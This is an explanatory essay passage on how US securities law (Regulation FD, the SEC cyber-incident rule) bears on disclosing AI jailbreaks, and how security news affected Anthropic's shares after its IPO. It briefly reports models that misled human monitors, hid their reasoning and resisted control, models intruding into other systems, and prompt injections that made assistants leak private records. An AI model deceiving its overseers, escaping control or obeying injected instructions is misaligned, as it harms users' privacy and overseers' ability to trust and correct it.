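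US law shields some forecasts from lawsuits if a company attaches meaningful warnings to them, but that statutory shield doesn't cover IPOs. A warning also gives little protection if the company knows that the event it warns about has already happened. A developer facing a serious, unrepaired jailbreak would protect itself and inform its investors better with a paragraph about that problem than with many pages of general warnings.

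OpenAI has no filing equivalent to Anthropic's, because it was still a private company in late November. Its investors can negotiate for information before they buy, and anti-fraud rules also protect them. But what they learn usually stays between them and OpenAI, whereas anyone, including customers and rivals, can read Anthropic's filing.

### Telling some shareholders first

A listed company has to be careful about giving material information to some investors before others. The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), adopted in 2000, covers disclosures to people such as stock analysts and fund managers, and to shareholders who seem likely to trade on what they learn. If the company deliberately gives one of them material information that isn't public, it must tell the public at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must tell the public promptly, normally within 24 hours or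 by the start of the next trading day, whichever is later.

This could interfere with the private exchange of jailbreaks. Google and Amazon own non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi, and Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's main cloud providers also compete with it. If Anthropic warns Amazon about a serious jailbreak in a model that Amazon's customers use, it is also giving information to a shareholder.

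An exception in Regulation FD usually solves this problem. A company may share material information privately with people who expressly agree to keep it confidential or who already owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers. The Forum's confidentiality terms appear to fit the exception, though outsiders can't read the full agreement. A well-drafted contract would also forbid trading on the information, because someone who agrees to keep it confidential hasn't necessarily agreed not to trade on it.

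The exception gives listed developers another reason to ask for NDAs. Regulation FD mostly doesn't cover ordinary customers and outside evaluators, but some customers also own shares, and a company's lawyers may prefer to have everyone sign. Such an NDA should stop a bank from telling its trading desk about a jailbreak, but it can still let the bank switch off the affected feature or tell its own customers to take precautions.

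Regulation FD doesn't cover an independent researcher who posts a jailbreak online, because she isn't acting for the company.

### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, then file a public report within four business days of deciding that it is. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The US attorney general can delay the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

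The rule treats consequences and methods differently, much as CERT/CC's policy on software flaws did. Companies don't have to reveal technical details about their systems, possible weaknesses or planned response if doing so would hinder the repair. Suppose thieves used a prompt injection to make a developer's AI assistant leak customer records. If the theft was material, the developer would have to describe it and its likely cost, but could leave out the text of the injection.

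Most AI security test results fall outside the rule, because it applies to unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. A tester who finds a jailbreak before launch has found a weakness, and no incident has occurred. The intrusions by Anthropic's models probably wouldn't have counted either, even if the company had been listed at the time, because the models got into other organisations' systems, though a listed victim might have had to report. OpenAI's agents breached OpenAI's own systems during the Hugging Face attack, and a listed developer in that position would have had to consider whether the breach was material.

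In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule's reporting requirement, arguing that early publicity can help attackers and interfere with investigations. The SEC may have changed the rule since then, so readers may want to check the current version before relying on it.

### Do security flaws move share prices?

Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, studied 147 announcements of flaws in commercial software. They used an event study, comparing each share's actual return around the announcement with the return predicted from its usual relationship with the market. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value when a flaw became public.

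The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, the vendor had no patch ready, the vendor was small, or it faced strong competition. If investors react to AI flaws in the same way, a developer can reduce its loss by repairing a jailbreak before announcing it. This supports a short embargo, but it also gives a developer that can't repair the flaw a reason not to disclose it.

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a fall of 0.6 per cent would be $9 billion, but a fall of that size would still be hard to detect in a single day's trading. Suppose a developer's share price typically moves by 4 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to flaws or the wider market. A researcher would need about 178 announcements to bring the standard error of the average fall down to 0.3 percentage points, half the size of the effect.

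A similar study of AI developers would have few share prices to examine, because until recently the best-known developers were private companies or parts of much larger groups. The nearest well-known case concerns accuracy rather than security. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. But Microsoft had presented a rival AI search engine the day before, so the mistake may explain only part of the fall.

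### The Axios report and Anthropic's shares

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the systems had reportedly been difficult or at times impossible to control. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

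Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of $83 for the first time that morning. They dropped by as much as 7.3 per cent, to $81.28, before the market opened, according to Gestión's *Anthropic cae bajo el precio de su OPI*. The evidence doesn't show that the Axios report caused the fall.

The shares were already falling. They closed their first day at about $97, 17 per cent above the IPO price, and the reported percentages imply that they had fallen roughly 10 per cent from that close by the evening of 23 November. On the 23rd they fell 1.4 per cent while most AI-related shares rose sharply, because Nvidia had brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive and investors were moving their money into other companies.

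The whole market was also weak on the 24th, with futures on the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, falling by as much as 2.5 per cent. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with that index, the market would explain 2.5 points of the 7.3-point fall, leaving 4.8 unexplained. If they normally moved twice as much, it would explain 5 points and leave 2.3. Three days of trading were too few to estimate the relationship reliably.

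The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* offers other explanations for the remaining fall. Fund manager Peter Andersen thought the shares had probably been overpriced at the IPO. Late on the 23rd, a filing showed that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the underwriters, the banks that ran the offering. The underwriters had also used their option to buy extra shares, which removed a possible source of support for the price. Huang's return could strengthen competition from open-weight models. The Axios report may also have contributed, but testing that would require at least its exact publication time and minute-by-minute prices.

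Whether investors should have heard about these tests earlier is a separate question. Anthropic had already warned them that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so some of the report added little to the total mix of information. Tests in which control was "at times impossible" would be more serious, but the account covers two companies and doesn't establish which one ran those tests or when. If Anthropic ran them before its prospectus took effect, the question is whether the prospectus described the problem specifically enough. If OpenAI ran them, Anthropic's prospectus didn't have to mention them.

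### Early warning or good publicity?

Shareholders want to hear about problems early, but they don't want the publicity to reduce the value of their shares. Suppose a share sells for $83, but an undisclosed jailbreak means it is worth $78. If the developer announces the flaw, its current shareholders lose $5 a share. If it says nothing, an owner can sell at $83, and the buyer loses the $5 when the news comes out. If concealment also leads to a slower repair and a lawsuit, the share may end up at $75. Silence therefore benefits shareholders who plan to sell soon and hurts those who plan to hold their shares for years. Much of the cost of a lawsuit falls on whoever still owns the shares, because the company usually pays.

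Investors may also punish a company for acting on a bad result. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had been right to wait. A developer that announces a delay can reduce this risk by saying that testers found a serious weakness. Otherwise, investors may suspect that the new model isn't very good.

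Pension and index funds own shares in many companies, so their interests differ from those of a shareholder in only one AI developer, who might oppose coordinated disclosure. AI shares have provided almost three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic. KSAT quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to public backlash and regulation across the industry. A fund that owns shares in several developers and their suppliers should therefore want Anthropic to tell Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, even if the disclosure embarrasses Anthropic.

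Some harms will never matter much to investors. Gestión puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in late October. If a hidden instruction made a library's email assistant expose readers' borrowing histories and Anthropic settled for $5 million, the settlement would be about 0.006 per cent of that figure. Unless the case revealed a wider weakness, Anthropic could reasonably treat it as immaterial and leave it out of its financial reports.

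*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. The readers in the library example would need one because a serious loss of their privacy might not affect Anthropic's share price. The second prospectus could include the failure rates and precautions that users need, regardless of their effect on the company's profits.
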